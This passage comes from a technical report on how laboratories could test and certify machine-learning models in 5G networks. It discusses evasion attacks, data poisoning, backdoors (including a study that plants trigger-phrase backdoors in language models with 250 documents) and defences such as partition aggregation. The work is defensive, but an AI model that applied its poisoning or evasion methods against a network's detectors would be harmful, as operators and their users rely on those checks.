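| New scenario | A | B | It also works in a network it has never met |
| Fine-tuning | A, then further training on part of B | Other records from B | The vendor can adapt it to a new network |
| Mixed training | A and B together | Other records from one of them | One model can serve both networks |

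The usual case numbers mean different things in different documents. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning Case 3 and mixed training Case 4. In 3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), mixed training is Case 3 and fine-tuning has no number.

According to Gao and colleagues, most published studies use only the same-scenario arrangement, which is the easiest to pass. They tested five models on a task called CSI feedback, in which a phone compresses its measurements of the radio channel and the base station reconstructs them. StarCANet, one of the best, was trained on a simulated conference room, where its reconstruction error was −35.2 decibels, or about 0.03% of the signal's power. On simulated city streets the error was −8.8 decibels, or about 13%, more than 400 times as large. After further training on the whole street training set, about 50,000 samples,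 the error on the streets fell to −35.5 decibels.

A model can perform better in a new scenario than in the one it was trained on. When StarCANet was trained on a simulated factory, its error was −30.6 decibels in the factory and lower, at −38.5 decibels, on a simulated highway. Testers therefore cannot tell in advance which unfamiliar setting will expose a weakness, so they need to test several.

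Models that locate phones show similar results. Lin describes one trained on 16,000 samples from a simulated factory and tested in another with the same density of clutter. Its accuracy dropped notably, although further training on 1,000 or 2,000 samples from the second factory helped. *5G Positioning Advancements with AI/ML* (2024) reports 3GPP's finding that about 10% of the original amount of data is enough to restore full accuracy when the new site differs slightly, for example by two nanoseconds in network timing error. When the layout or clutter differs, retraining takes about as much data as training from scratch.

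These experiments all concern radio signals and involve no attacks, but they suggest that a model's good score on one operator's traffic would be weak evidence of how it would score on another's. Normal traffic varies with coverage, so a water meter in a city with a strong signal may register once a night, while an identical meter in a rural basement may need five attempts.

RAN4 also found that specifying how to generate test data may not be enough to make a test repeatable. Its member companies generated datasets from the same simulation settings, then tried to make their halves of a CSI feedback model work together. The score for how closely the reconstructed channel matched the original varied by as much as 30–50%, depending on whose data the companies used for training and testing. When they trained and tested on one dataset pooled from MediaTek, Ericsson, vivo, Oppo and Nokia, the variation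 fell to about ±2%.

Laboratories testing the abnormal-device model would therefore probably need to share actual records. But vendors can train on any records they see, so a fixed public test set would gradually come to measure only familiarity with it. Accredited laboratories could instead share records that vendors never receive. A third party could still repeat the test, as the GSMA requires, but only with access to those records.

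### Inputs chosen by an attacker

A laboratory can use a random sample to estimate how often the model fails on typical inputs, but an attacker can choose atypical ones. Suppose the model misses only the hijacked meters that contact exactly four addresses a night, and these are 0.1% of the hijacked meters sampled. An attacker who learns this can program every hijacked meter to contact four addresses, and the model will miss them all. The laboratory's 0.1% was correct for the devices it sampled, but it does not predict the failure rate under attack.

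The attacker does not need to understand the model. Suppose someone who controls 3,000 meters gives each a different, randomly chosen pattern of behaviour, and each pattern has a 0.1% chance of escaping detection. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the operator cuts off the meters that the model flags, the attacker can see which ones stay connected and copy their behaviour. An attacker would therefore need about as many guesses to evade the model as the 3,000 clean trials used to certify it. An attacker with a copy of the model could search for a weakness offline and would probably need far fewer attempts on the live network.

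This kind of test is even less likely to detect a backdoor. The laboratory could run a million random trials without including the trigger, and the model's true failure rate on typical inputs would be close to zero.

Laboratories can still calculate a meaningful rate for an attack if the specification describes exactly how to carry it out. For example, they could alter the records of 400 hijacked meters by a fixed procedure and apply the same pass rule as before. The result would apply only to that procedure at that strength, and an attacker could use a different one.

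### A certificate in three parts

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, propose a scheme that includes such details in the certificate. They start from conventional certification, which they write as ⟨*p*, *ToC*, *E*⟩, where *p* is the property to certify, *ToC* (target of certification) is the exact thing the certificate applies to, and *E* is the procedure for collecting evidence. A certification authority defines all three, and an accredited laboratory collects the evidence. The base station's encryption test fits this form: the property is that control messages are confidential, the target is a named release of the base station, and the procedure is to capture encrypted messages.

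In their view, machine learning causes four problems for this structure:

- **Target.** Conventional schemes list components with clear, predictable behaviour. A trained model's behaviour also depends on its data and training, which lie outside such a list.
- **Property.** Confidentiality has an accepted definition, and testers can choose separately how to check it. "Robustness" means little until someone specifies which attacks the model must withstand and how the tester creates them.
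- **Evidence.** Tests of an application's interfaces show how it responds, and may miss problems in how the model came to be.
- **Pipelines.** An application may contain several models that feed one another, so a certificate for the whole has to combine the results for its parts.

They leave the fourth problem to future work. For the others, they divide the target into data, process and model. The data part covers the records used to train and validate the model, the process part covers how the vendor trained it, and the model part covers how the finished model behaves in operation. Each part has its own property, target and evidence, so it can pass or fail on its own.

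The example is a program that detects malware from a computer's performance measurements, so it is fairly similar to the abnormal-device model. It uses deep learning and was trained on both real and artificially generated data. The property to be certified was robustness to evasion, meaning that the program still detects malware after an attacker has altered the measurements to hide it.

| Part | Property | Evidence | Verdict |
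|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training set contains no poisoned samples | A poisoning detector flagged none | Pass |
| Process | Training included two protective techniques | Inspection of the training code and saved intermediate versions found neither | Fail |
| Model | Attacks on the finished model are ineffective | Recall of 0 on altered malware samples, where the rule required more than 0.95 | Fail |

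The model classified every altered malware sample as harmless, so its recall on those samples, meaning the share of malware it detected, was zero. Anisetti and colleagues attribute this failure to the absence of two techniques. One is adversarial training, in which engineers add altered samples with the correct labels to the training data. The other is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise so that small changes to an input have less effect.

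The pass rule specifies no sample size or confidence level. That didn't matter here because the recall was zero, but it would have mattered if the result had been close to the threshold. A recall of 0.96 would pass, for example, even though the lower confidence bound on 400 samples would be only about 0.944.

The process rule is also questionable because it checks for two particular techniques. A vendor with a better defence would fail, while one that applied the listed techniques badly could pass. A telecoms specification with this rule would need revising whenever researchers broke one of the techniques or invented a better one.

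The division into data, process and model is itself more convincing, and NESAS already covers part of it. Its audits roughly correspond to process and its laboratory tests to model. Neither covers training data, which Anisetti and colleagues also describe as the new part. They suggest that its counterpart in conventional certification would be an assessment of the programmer's experience and skills.

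They say that no existing certification scheme can be adapted to machine learning. This seems too strong, since their own proposal keeps the authority, the accredited laboratory and the three-element certificate. It also conflicts with the 2020 survey's suggestion of extending the telecoms method. NESAS could probably keep its structure under such an extension, although most of the new test cases would differ greatly from those in a SCAS.

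### What a clean data verdict proves

The malware detector's one pass deserves the most suspicion. The detector passed the requirement that its training set contain no poisoned samples because one detection method, adapted from earlier research, had flagged none. That result is good evidence only if the method can reliably detect poisoned samples.

The method, called deep k-NN, compares each training sample with the samples that the model treats as most similar. If most of these neighbours have a different label, the sample is suspicious. This works well when a few poisoned samples sit among many clean ones. But the attacker who controls a few thousand water meters increases their traffic together, week by week, so the nearest neighbours of each poisoned record may be other poisoned records, also labelled "normal". The method would then probably not flag them.

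The detector may also miss every poisoned sample, even when there are many. If it had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it would miss all of ten samples only about once in ten million times. But an attacker usually makes all the samples in the same way, so a detector that misses one may miss them all. If the specification names the detector, the attacker can also test samples against it beforehand and use only those it misses.

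A rule that allows no flagged samples can also fail clean training data. If the detector wrongly flags one clean record in a thousand, a training set of a million clean records would produce about 1,000 false alarms and fail. The vendor would have to remove those records or have someone investigate them, and either option would need its own rules. A vendor might also prefer a less sensitive detector, which would make a pass easier to get but less informative.

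A certificate should therefore state that a named version of a detector, at stated settings, flagged none of a stated number of records. It should not state that the data contains no poison, because the evidence cannot support that claim. The result is meaningful only if the laboratory also knows how much of the poisoned data the detector finds when some is present.

### Integrity of a file and integrity of a model

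Confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard goals of information security, have the same gap between what the familiar word suggests and what a laboratory can show. For a file, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. A vendor can demonstrate this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. A model trained on poisoned records still has a valid fingerprint, because nobody altered the file after training.

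Anisetti and colleagues therefore divide integrity among the three parts. Nobody should be able to alter the training data, the training process should include protection against manipulated inputs, and the packaged model should be tamper-proof. Later work from the same university, *ML Assurance in 6G-Enabled Edge-Cloud Continuum Workflows* (Berto, 2025), argues that the conventional definitions of the three goals do not carry over to ML models unchanged. It proposes new definitions and a method for assessing them. Its experiment applies the new definition of model integrity to a realistic MLOps pipeline, the chain of software that trains, packages and deploys models.

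This is closer to telecoms than the malware detector is, because a vendor could add such checks to the pipeline that delivers models to the network. It has been demonstrated on only one pipeline and for one property.

### How much is ordinary software

An ML product such as the NWDAF is largely ordinary software. The code that receives records, stores the model file, checks who may request a score and writes the logs follows written rules, so the existing tests apply to it. Attackers may also prefer to target this part of the product, because stealing an administrator's password and replacing the model file could be much easier than poisoning months of training data.

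ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) supports this view. It lists nine possible causes of information security problems in ML systems, at least five of which are familiar to testers of network equipment: missing encryption, insecure transmission channels, unauthorised access, insecure deployment environments and denial-of-service attacks. Evasion and poisoned training data appear in a separate list. The same applies in the radio network, where, according to *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026), open test centres check products against interface specifications and test combinations of equipment from several vendors. A test centre can check that a message is in the specified format whether a model or a programmer's rule produced its content.

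Ordinary code can also limit the damage from a bad model. For example, an NWDAF might have a fixed rule that requires an engineer's approval to disconnect more than 100 devices an hour because of a model's score. A laboratory could test that rule in an afternoon and get a clear pass or fail. RAN4 follows a related principle in 3GPP's draft, which keeps the existing requirements for conventional radio procedures in force while a phone is using AI.

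Alavirad and colleagues would go further and test the models themselves as "black boxes", examining their outputs but not their inner workings. They expect networks to contain algorithms from many providers, and with this approach vendors would not have to reveal their designs. The malware detector example seems to support this approach, because the test of the finished model was enough to fail it and a buyer hardly needed to know that the training had been deficient too. Anisetti and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the three results together help users understand why the model failed.

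Backdoors are a better reason to certify the data and the training process along with the model. When black-box tests miss a backdoor's trigger, examining the data or the training process has at least some chance of finding where the attacker got in. The case for certifying all three is therefore strongest when the model's own test results are good.

Applied to the abnormal-device model, the scheme would have a target with three new parts and one familiar one.

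| Part of the target | What the certificate would have to identify | Nearest existing check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A frozen copy of the training records, with their sources and collection dates | None in NESAS |
| Process | The training code, its settings and the log of the run that produced the model | The NESAS audit of software development |
| Model | The model file, by its digital fingerprint, and the score at which it raises an alarm | Tests of storage and transfer, which ignore behaviour |
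| Surrounding software | The NWDAF release and its configuration | TS 33.521 and TS 33.117 |

The certificate has to include the alarm score because an operator who lowers it will catch more hijacked meters, and disturb more that have not been hijacked, without changing the model. Responsibility for failures is harder to write down. Other core functions, often from other vendors, produce the records that the model scores, so a fault in one of those functions could make a sound model fail. *Fueling the Next Quantum Leap in Cellular Networks* raised the same question about radio models split between a phone and a base station, namely which node has failed the test when several contribute to a poor result.

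## Testing and certifying the data sources

The training records for the abnormal-device model come from several sources, even for a single water meter. The meter reports how well it receives nearby base stations, and the base station adds its own measurements. In the core network, one function (the AMF) records each registration and the meter's location, another (the SMF) sets up its data sessions, and a third (the UPF) carries its traffic and can count the bytes. Management logs might show when a technician moved a batch of meters. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) includes free-text trouble tickets as well as the usual measurements of throughput and delay.

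The NWDAF gathers these records, but getting them to it may require extra software. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025) describes a working NWDAF for open-source 5G cores. The developers of this NWDAF built a service for it that lets the UPF report data in real time.

| Step | Who controls it | What the receiver can authenticate | What a laboratory could test |
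|---|---|---|---|
| Meter or phone | Its owner, or whoever has hijacked it | The secret key on its SIM | Whether the NWDAF holds back impossible reports, such as two distant locations within a minute |
| Base station | The operator, or an intruder | The base station's own credentials | Whether the network rejects forged or altered reports |
| Core functions | The operator, using vendors' software | Each function's identity and permissions | Whether the NWDAF refuses data from an unauthorised function |
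| Management logs | The operator's staff and contractors | The account behind each entry | Whether a later edit leaves a trace |
| Preparation and labelling | The vendor or a subcontractor | The person or program behind each change | Whether the same raw records and code produce the same prepared records |
| Training set | The vendor | The vendor's signature on the frozen copy | Whether training stops if someone changes one label |
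| Live feed | The operator that bought the product | The same credentials as in the first four rows | How the product handles simulated sources |

The training set and the live feed may come from different networks. A vendor might train the model on one operator's records and sell it to twenty others, so a certificate for the training data would cover sources that most buyers don't have.

Attackers can enter at several of these steps. *Rogue Cell* (2025) lists published attacks on Open RAN, the multi-vendor form of the radio network, in which the attacker controls a phone, an application or, in its own experiment, a whole cell. Phones and other devices are probably the easiest of these to obtain in bulk. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of Open RAN data, mentions botnets of compromised devices that report manipulated measurements. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis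 and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) describes how the network's controller stores the false measurements along with the wrong classifications they caused, and how engineers later retrain the model on both.

### Genuine, unaltered and true

A certificate could attest that a record came from a genuine source, that nobody altered it in transit, or that its content is true. Cryptography can support the first two claims. A phone uses the secret key on its SIM to prove its identity to the network, which then protects the messages they exchange. *Standing Firm in 5G* (2025), which proposes a way to train models across many phones, assumes that after this step an eavesdropper cannot forge a valid message without access to a compromised device.

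A hijacked meter still has the right key, so the network accepts whatever it reports. The network can verify that the sender has the key, but not that it is the original meter, because an attacker who extracts the key from a SIM can put it in a second device.

Whether a record's content is true depends partly on which device measured it. A meter can misreport the signal strength it receives. It cannot falsify the UPF's byte count, but it can raise that count by sending more data. When hijacked meters slowly increase their traffic, the resulting records are accurate, but the label "normal" is false. A signature cannot reveal this error, because it is valid whether or not the label is correct.

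For data, as for models, the word "integrity" can hide the difference between being unchanged and being accurate and complete. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) defines it as "assurance of the accuracy and completeness of information and processing methods", but a valid fingerprint shows only that the data have not changed since the fingerprint was made. The certificate would be clearer if it stated each claim separately and left out any that the laboratory did not test.

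### Provenance records and signed datasets

A provenance record states where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. This later history matters because engineers rarely train on raw data. According to ETSI, preparation may include putting measurements on a common scale, combining many inputs into a few, deleting duplicates and removing private data. Each step changes the data, so a signature made at the source no longer matches. The vendor therefore needs to log the code version and the fingerprints of the input and output data for each step. A laboratory could then rerun the code on a few batches and compare fingerprints.

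If the vendor strips out every device identity to meet privacy rules, nobody can later remove the records of a meter that turns out to have been hijacked. Replacing each identity with a consistent code name would keep each device's records linked to it, but the records would still describe an individual device.

Once the dataset is ready, the vendor can seal it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) describes doing this with a Merkle tree, a structure for fingerprinting many records at once. The software calculates a fingerprint for each record from its identifier, label and files. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains. The vendor signs the root. Changing any label changes the root, which stops the training software from starting. Checking that one record belongs to a dataset of 100 million takes only about 27 fingerprints.

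This would make a good test case under the GSMA's rules. The laboratory changes one label, starts the training software and checks whether the software stops. Any other laboratory would get the same result.

Dahme overstates the method's value, however, in calling such cryptographic measures the only reliable defences against the attacks in the paper. The software builds the tree after the data has been prepared, so if a labelling contractor has already marked 500 hijacked meters as normal, the vendor will sign the wrong labels. Correcting them later will break the seal, just as tampering would.

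### Quality measures and outlier detection

A laboratory can also examine the records. It could calculate the share with missing fields, the number of duplicates, the period covered, and the number of examples of each type of device. These measures are easy to repeat, and they catch honest mistakes, such as a training set with no rural meters. ETSI says that techniques for assessing data quality also apply to security. However, these measures are unlikely to catch a careful attacker, because the poisoned meter records are complete, recent and free of duplicates. Cleaning the data can do harm if it removes unusual records, since most examples of hijacked devices are unusual.

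Outlier detection targets tampering more directly. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) tested it on the kind of false measurements a compromised base station might send. They emulated a network with 50 devices and three base stations for three hours, recording six measurements per device every second, including throughput and the radio resources used. For some devices, they replaced the real values with synthetic ones drawn from the device's own statistics but scaled up by 20% to 50%. They then tested whether a neural network could tell the real values from the false ones.

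The detector caught between 62% and 99% of the false data, and did best when the values were greatly exaggerated and it could examine a long run of reports. The attack was fairly crude, and the researchers trained and tested the detector on the same kind of forgery. A meter that raises its traffic by 1% a week would probably be harder to detect, although Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that smaller changes also tend to do less damage.

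Simple methods can detect false data when the attack is also simple. In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues at Lund University and Ericsson (2024) simulated an attack in which devices fed false movements to an NWDAF-style model. A standard clustering algorithm separated the false movements from real ones because the attacking devices stayed in each cell for the same length of time. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker could randomise the timing.

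A specification could turn outlier detection into a fair test by having the laboratory add the poisoned records itself. The laboratory would make, say, 400 of them by a published method, mix them into a copy of the training set and ask the vendor to run its detector. As in the test of the model itself, finding 388 of the 400 would be enough to show a detection rate of at least 95%, though only for that method. The laboratory would also have to count the clean records that the detector flagged. The certificate could then give both rates and name the method.

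### Why a percentage is a poor pass mark

Experiments on poisoning suggest that no single percentage of bad records, such as 0.1%, would be a suitable threshold for failing a training set.

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) used real mobile traffic data from Milan. In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's numbers to a server, which combines them. The participants were 100 base stations, and the attacker added fake ones that sent changes designed to ruin the traffic forecasts. The server took the median of the changes, a standard defence against extreme values.

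*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested an intrusion detector that runs on a simulated quantum computer. The researchers relabelled some of the 1,134 attack records in the training data as harmless. Dahme similarly relabelled trucks as cars in recordings of traffic at junctions in Melbourne. Dahme's task is not a telecoms one, but like the abnormal-device model, it depends on a rare class.

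In the largest experiment, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a backdoored model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

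| Experiment | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecasts | 10% of base stations | Average error rose from 0.211 to 0.258 |
| Traffic forecasts | 20% of base stations | Average error reached 100, the highest value recorded |
| Intrusion detector | 10% of attack labels | The detector missed no attacks |
| Intrusion detector | 15% of attack labels | The detector missed 38.7% of attacks |
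| Truck recogniser | 0.5% of all labels, or about 26% of truck labels | The model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars |
| Smallest language model | 250 documents, or 0.0035% of the text | The backdoor worked |
| Largest language model | 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the text | The backdoor worked |

A 1% limit would have been stricter than necessary for the traffic forecasts and more than 6,000 times too loose for the largest language model. The percentages are also measured against different totals. In the truck experiment, the 48 wrong labels were a tiny part of the dataset but a quarter of the trucks. Suppose the abnormal-device model learns from 100 million records, of which 2,000 show hijacked devices. An attacker who relabels 500 of those 2,000 changes 0.0005% of the data but a quarter of the examples that matter most.

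Dahme also shows why overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack. If a class makes up a share *β* of the test data, misclassifying the whole class can lower overall accuracy by at most *β*. If one test record in 10,000 shows a hijacked device, a model that misses all of them loses at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The truck recogniser's accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack changed the 48 labels. Some of the paper's other figures are doubtful, since one run supposedly relabelled 192 trucks when the training set had only about 182. The bound on accuracy doesn't depend on those figures.

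The language model result is the most worrying for a percentage rule because it suggests that the number of poisoned records an attacker needs may not grow with the dataset. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both, though 100 were too few. When Souly and colleagues further trained existing models on a particular task, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. These numbers may not carry over to an abnormal-device model, which could be far smaller and take only a few dozen inputs. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors would survive the safety training language models normally get before release.

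If the number did carry over, a limit of 0.1% on 100 million records would allow 100,000 bad ones, 400 times as many as the attacker needs. Checking a random sample wouldn't help much either. A laboratory would have to examine about 1.2 million records to have a 95% chance of including even one of 250 poisoned ones, and it would also need a way to recognise it.

A better rule would use absolute numbers for each class and source. For example, the laboratory could plant 50, 250 and 1,000 poisoned records, have the vendor retrain the model each time, and measure how many hijacked devices the model then misses. This would be expensive but, unlike a percentage, it would measure the harm done by a known attack.

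### Limits on each source's influence

If nobody can reliably find all the bad records, the vendor can try to limit the damage from any one source, most simply by capping the number of records from each device. In the simulation by Al Atiiq and colleagues, 10,000 honest commuters produced 110,811 records, about 11 each, while 200 attacking devices, 2% of the total, produced 142,560, more than half of the data. Each pair of attacking devices generated its records by sharing one cloned identity and taking turns to connect in different places, so that the network recorded a single phone jumping back and forth.

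In the main experiment, 100 such devices cut the model's overall accuracy from 75% to 40%. The model was already trained, and its predictions for honest phones were as good as before. The average fell because the attackers' movements were hard to predict. The researchers warn that the operator could see the lower average and retrain the model on the false data. A cap of 20 records per identity would have cut the records from the 200 devices to 2,000, or less than 2% of the total. A laboratory could test such a cap in minutes by sending thousands of records from one device and counting how many reached the training set.

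In federated learning, the server can instead give less weight to suspicious participants. Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, compare each participant's changes with a central value for the whole group, reduce the weight of those far from it, and keep a reputation score from one round to the next. On a 5G dataset of more than three million records, with some participants attacking, the choice of rule made an enormous difference:

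| Rule for combining the changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, which discards the extremes | 22.85% |
| Krum, which picks the change closest to its neighbours | 23.73% |
| Median | 71.24% |
| Bulyan, which combines selection and trimming | 96.15% |
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | 98.66% |

All five rules are supposed to resist attack, so a specification that only required "robust aggregation" would allow some that fail badly. The best result may also not hold in real networks, where traffic varies widely between base stations. According to the method section, the data was divided uniformly among the participants, which makes honest ones look alike and attackers easier to spot. In the Milan study, every rule tested failed against the researchers' own attack when 20% of the base stations were fake. Their new defence did best, but the average error still rose from 0.211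 without an attack to 72.

### A provable limit from partition aggregation

The results so far apply only to the attacks that researchers tried. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds for any attack on a limited amount of the training data. The method divides the data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its group.

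Suppose the vendor divides its data sources into 100 groups and trains 100 abnormal-device models. For a particular meter, 70 models vote "normal" and 30 vote "abnormal", so the answer is "normal". An attacker who fully controls one group can at most switch one vote, which narrows the lead by two. The number of corrupted groups that the answer is certain to survive is:

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

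Here *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winning answer, *n*₂ is the number for the other, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term *t* is 0 if the winning answer would also win a tie, and 1 if it would lose one. If "normal" wins by 70 votes to 30, the result holds with up to 20 corrupted groups when ties count as "normal", and up to 19 when they count as "abnormal". An attacker therefore needs to corrupt 21 or 20 groups to change it. At 55 votes to 45, six or five are enough. A cleverly hijacked meter is likely to produce a close vote, so the guarantee is weakest where the operator most wants it.

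The proof rests on several assumptions:

- **Separate groups.** No record may affect more than one model, including indirectly. Levine and Feizi corrected some earlier code that put images on a common scale using figures from the entire training set, which would have let one group influence the rest. A contractor who labels the data for all 100 groups would create the same problem.
- **Fixed assignment.** An attacker must not be able to move other sources' records between groups. Levine and Feizi assign each record by its content, so altering one can affect two groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Assigning all of a device's records by its identity avoids this.
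- **Repeatable training.** The same data must always produce the same model, so engineers have to fix the order of the records and the random choices made during training. This would also let a laboratory retrain a few of the models and check that they match.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the original answer was right. If 70 models wrongly classify a hijacked meter as normal, the guarantee protects that error as well as it would protect a correct answer.

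How the vendor forms the groups matters even more than the formula. If it assigns devices at random, an attacker with 20 meters would reach about 18 of the 100 groups on average, and one with 1,000 would almost certainly reach all of them, so the guarantee would give no protection against the attacker with a few thousand meters. The vendor could instead put all the meters from one water company in the same group, so that hijacking the whole fleet would corrupt only one vote. But many of the other models might then have been trained without any water-meter data, and their votes on water meters would be little better than guesses.

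Smaller training sets also make each model less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this loss of accuracy on three standard image datasets. The last column of the table gives the number of added or deleted training images that the method provably tolerates for half of the test images.

| Training images | Groups | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
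| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photos | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photos | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

For the digits, which are easy to recognise, using more groups strengthened the guarantee and reduced accuracy slightly. For the photos and signs, it weakened the guarantee and reduced accuracy, because each model had too little training data. An operator that divided 100 million records among 100 models would still have a million for each, but its 2,000 hijacked examples would come to only 20 per model.

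*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with Open RAN in mind, though it too used the small photos. Accuracy stayed at around 80% with 15 groups but was about 50% with 500. Using 500 groups also took over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10%. With 15 groups, the attack caused fewer than 1% of the targeted errors until more than 15% of the data was poisoned, and 28% when 40% was poisoned. At those levels nearly every group would contain poisoned images, so the proof would give no guarantee. The method can therefore protect better in practice than the proof guarantees, at least against the one attack tested.

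*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the idea by training several models on each record according to a fixed plan, which gives stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Voting also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

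Partition aggregation suits certification unusually well, because a laboratory can check the guarantee by counting votes. A specification might require the answer to be correct, and to stay the same if any five groups were corrupted, for at least 90% of 2,000 test devices. Two laboratories with the same models and test records would reach the same verdict. They would still have to check that the vendor had kept the groups separate.

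### What the data standards ask for

None of the main standards on training data contains a test like this. ETSI's 2021 report on the data supply chain reviewed how organisations obtain and share training data, and found no legal, policy or standards framework specifically for protecting it. ETSI thought ordinary cybersecurity practice could deal with many of the threats, but that guidance written for AI data would still be useful. The report also covers federated learning, cryptography and the analysis of datasets and models as ways to preserve integrity. It sets out general principles and no binding requirements, so it cannot serve as a pass-or-fail test for vendors.

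The first four parts of the international series ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for analytics and machine learning, were published later, in 2024. The series is closer to something an auditor could use. Part 2 defines measures of data quality, and Part 3 sets requirements for how an organisation manages that quality. In 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published QUAIDAL, a guide to the quality of AI training data.

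ETSI's report starts from an attacker who tampers with data, while the ISO/IEC series and the BSI's guide start from whether the data is fit for its purpose. The poisoned meter records could therefore meet the quality standards.

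## Testing the trained model

Poisoned records that pass every check on the training data may still change how the finished model behaves, so the laboratory may detect them when it tests the model. It can also look for weaknesses unrelated to poisoning. The table lists five tests for the abnormal-device model.

| Test | Input | Procedure | Measure | Access needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
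| Integrity of the model file | The installed product and the vendor's signed list of fingerprints | Recompute the fingerprints, then try to load an altered file and an outdated one | Whether the product refuses both | An administrator's account | A backdoored model can have a valid fingerprint |
| Evasion | Records of hijacked devices | Change what an attacker could change, within a stated budget | Share of devices the model still flags | The model's scores; its internal numbers for stronger attacks | Another attack may succeed |
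| Copying the model | Records of any devices | Collect the model's answers and train a second model on them | How well attacks designed on the copy work on the original | Answers only | A better copying method may exist |
| Recovery of training data | Devices in the training set and similar ones outside it | Guess from the scores which devices were in it | Correct guesses at a fixed rate of wrong ones | Scores and the vendor's list of training devices | A better attack may recover more |
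| Backdoor search | Records of hijacked devices | Look for one small change that makes the model score many of them as normal | Share of deliberately planted backdoors that the same search finds | The model's internal numbers | The trigger may have a form the search does not cover |

### The model file and its settings

The file test gives the clearest result. The laboratory changes one byte of the model file and checks that the product refuses to load it. The product should also refuse an old model, even if its signature is valid, because an attacker might reinstall a version with a known weakness.

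The fingerprints have to cover more than the model file. In *SAGE-5GC*, Manca, Scano and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector of malicious traffic in the 5G core. The detector missed 98.4% of the altered attack packets when it read raw measurements, and none when the software first put the measurements on a common scale. If a product keeps its scaling settings in a separate configuration file, an intruder could weaken the detector by editing that file, without changing the model.

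A signature also proves little about behaviour. In Open RAN, the controller checks an application's certificate and signed package before running it. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja et al., 2025) points out that a signed application can still contain dormant malicious code, and that most controllers don't monitor applications once they are running. If the operator has given such an application too many permissions, it can overwrite the measurements that another application's model reads, and that model would then make bad decisions even though its own file is unchanged.

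### Evasion tests on detectors in the 5G core

The experiment by Manca and colleagues is the closest published match to the abnormal-device model. Their detectors examine PFCP, the protocol the core's session function uses to control the function that carries users' traffic. The researchers used a public dataset with five attacks, including a flood of session requests and the use of forged messages to delete users' sessions. They trained twelve standard detectors on 21,341 normal packets and combined some of the detectors into four ensembles. The test set had 4,732 normal packets and 1,085 attack packets.

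The simulated attacker could inject packets and see each one's abnormality score. It knew how the software turned packets into measurements but not how the detector worked. The researchers let it change only fields that could be altered without making the packet invalid or the attack ineffective. They first tried one random change per packet, then two kinds of guided search that tested up to 100 versions of each packet and repeatedly modified those with the lowest scores.

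| Detector | Attacks detected before alteration | Alarms that were real | Altered attacks missed, worse of the two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble, unscaled data | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Another ensemble, scaled data | 98.8% | 99.5% | 50% |
| Histogram method, unscaled data | 97.7% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Histogram method, scaled data | 94.6% | 86.4% | 0% |
| Isolation forest, scaled data | 96.9% | 65.7% | 0.2% |
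| Principal components, unscaled data | 78.2% | 36.3% | 0% |

The detector with the best ordinary results missed every attack altered in the search. A laboratory that tried only one random change per packet would not have found this weakness, because all six detectors caught every packet altered that way. The principal components method withstood the search, but almost two thirds of its alarms were false, so an evasion test also needs a limit on false alarms.

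The ordinary results also deserve some suspicion. The flood accounts for 1,026 of the 1,085 attack packets, so a detector could miss all four other attacks and still detect 94.6% of the packets. The ensembles also had an advantage because their final stage learned from a validation set. The paper describes this set as free of malicious packets, but its own packet count includes 1,085 of them, from the same five attacks.

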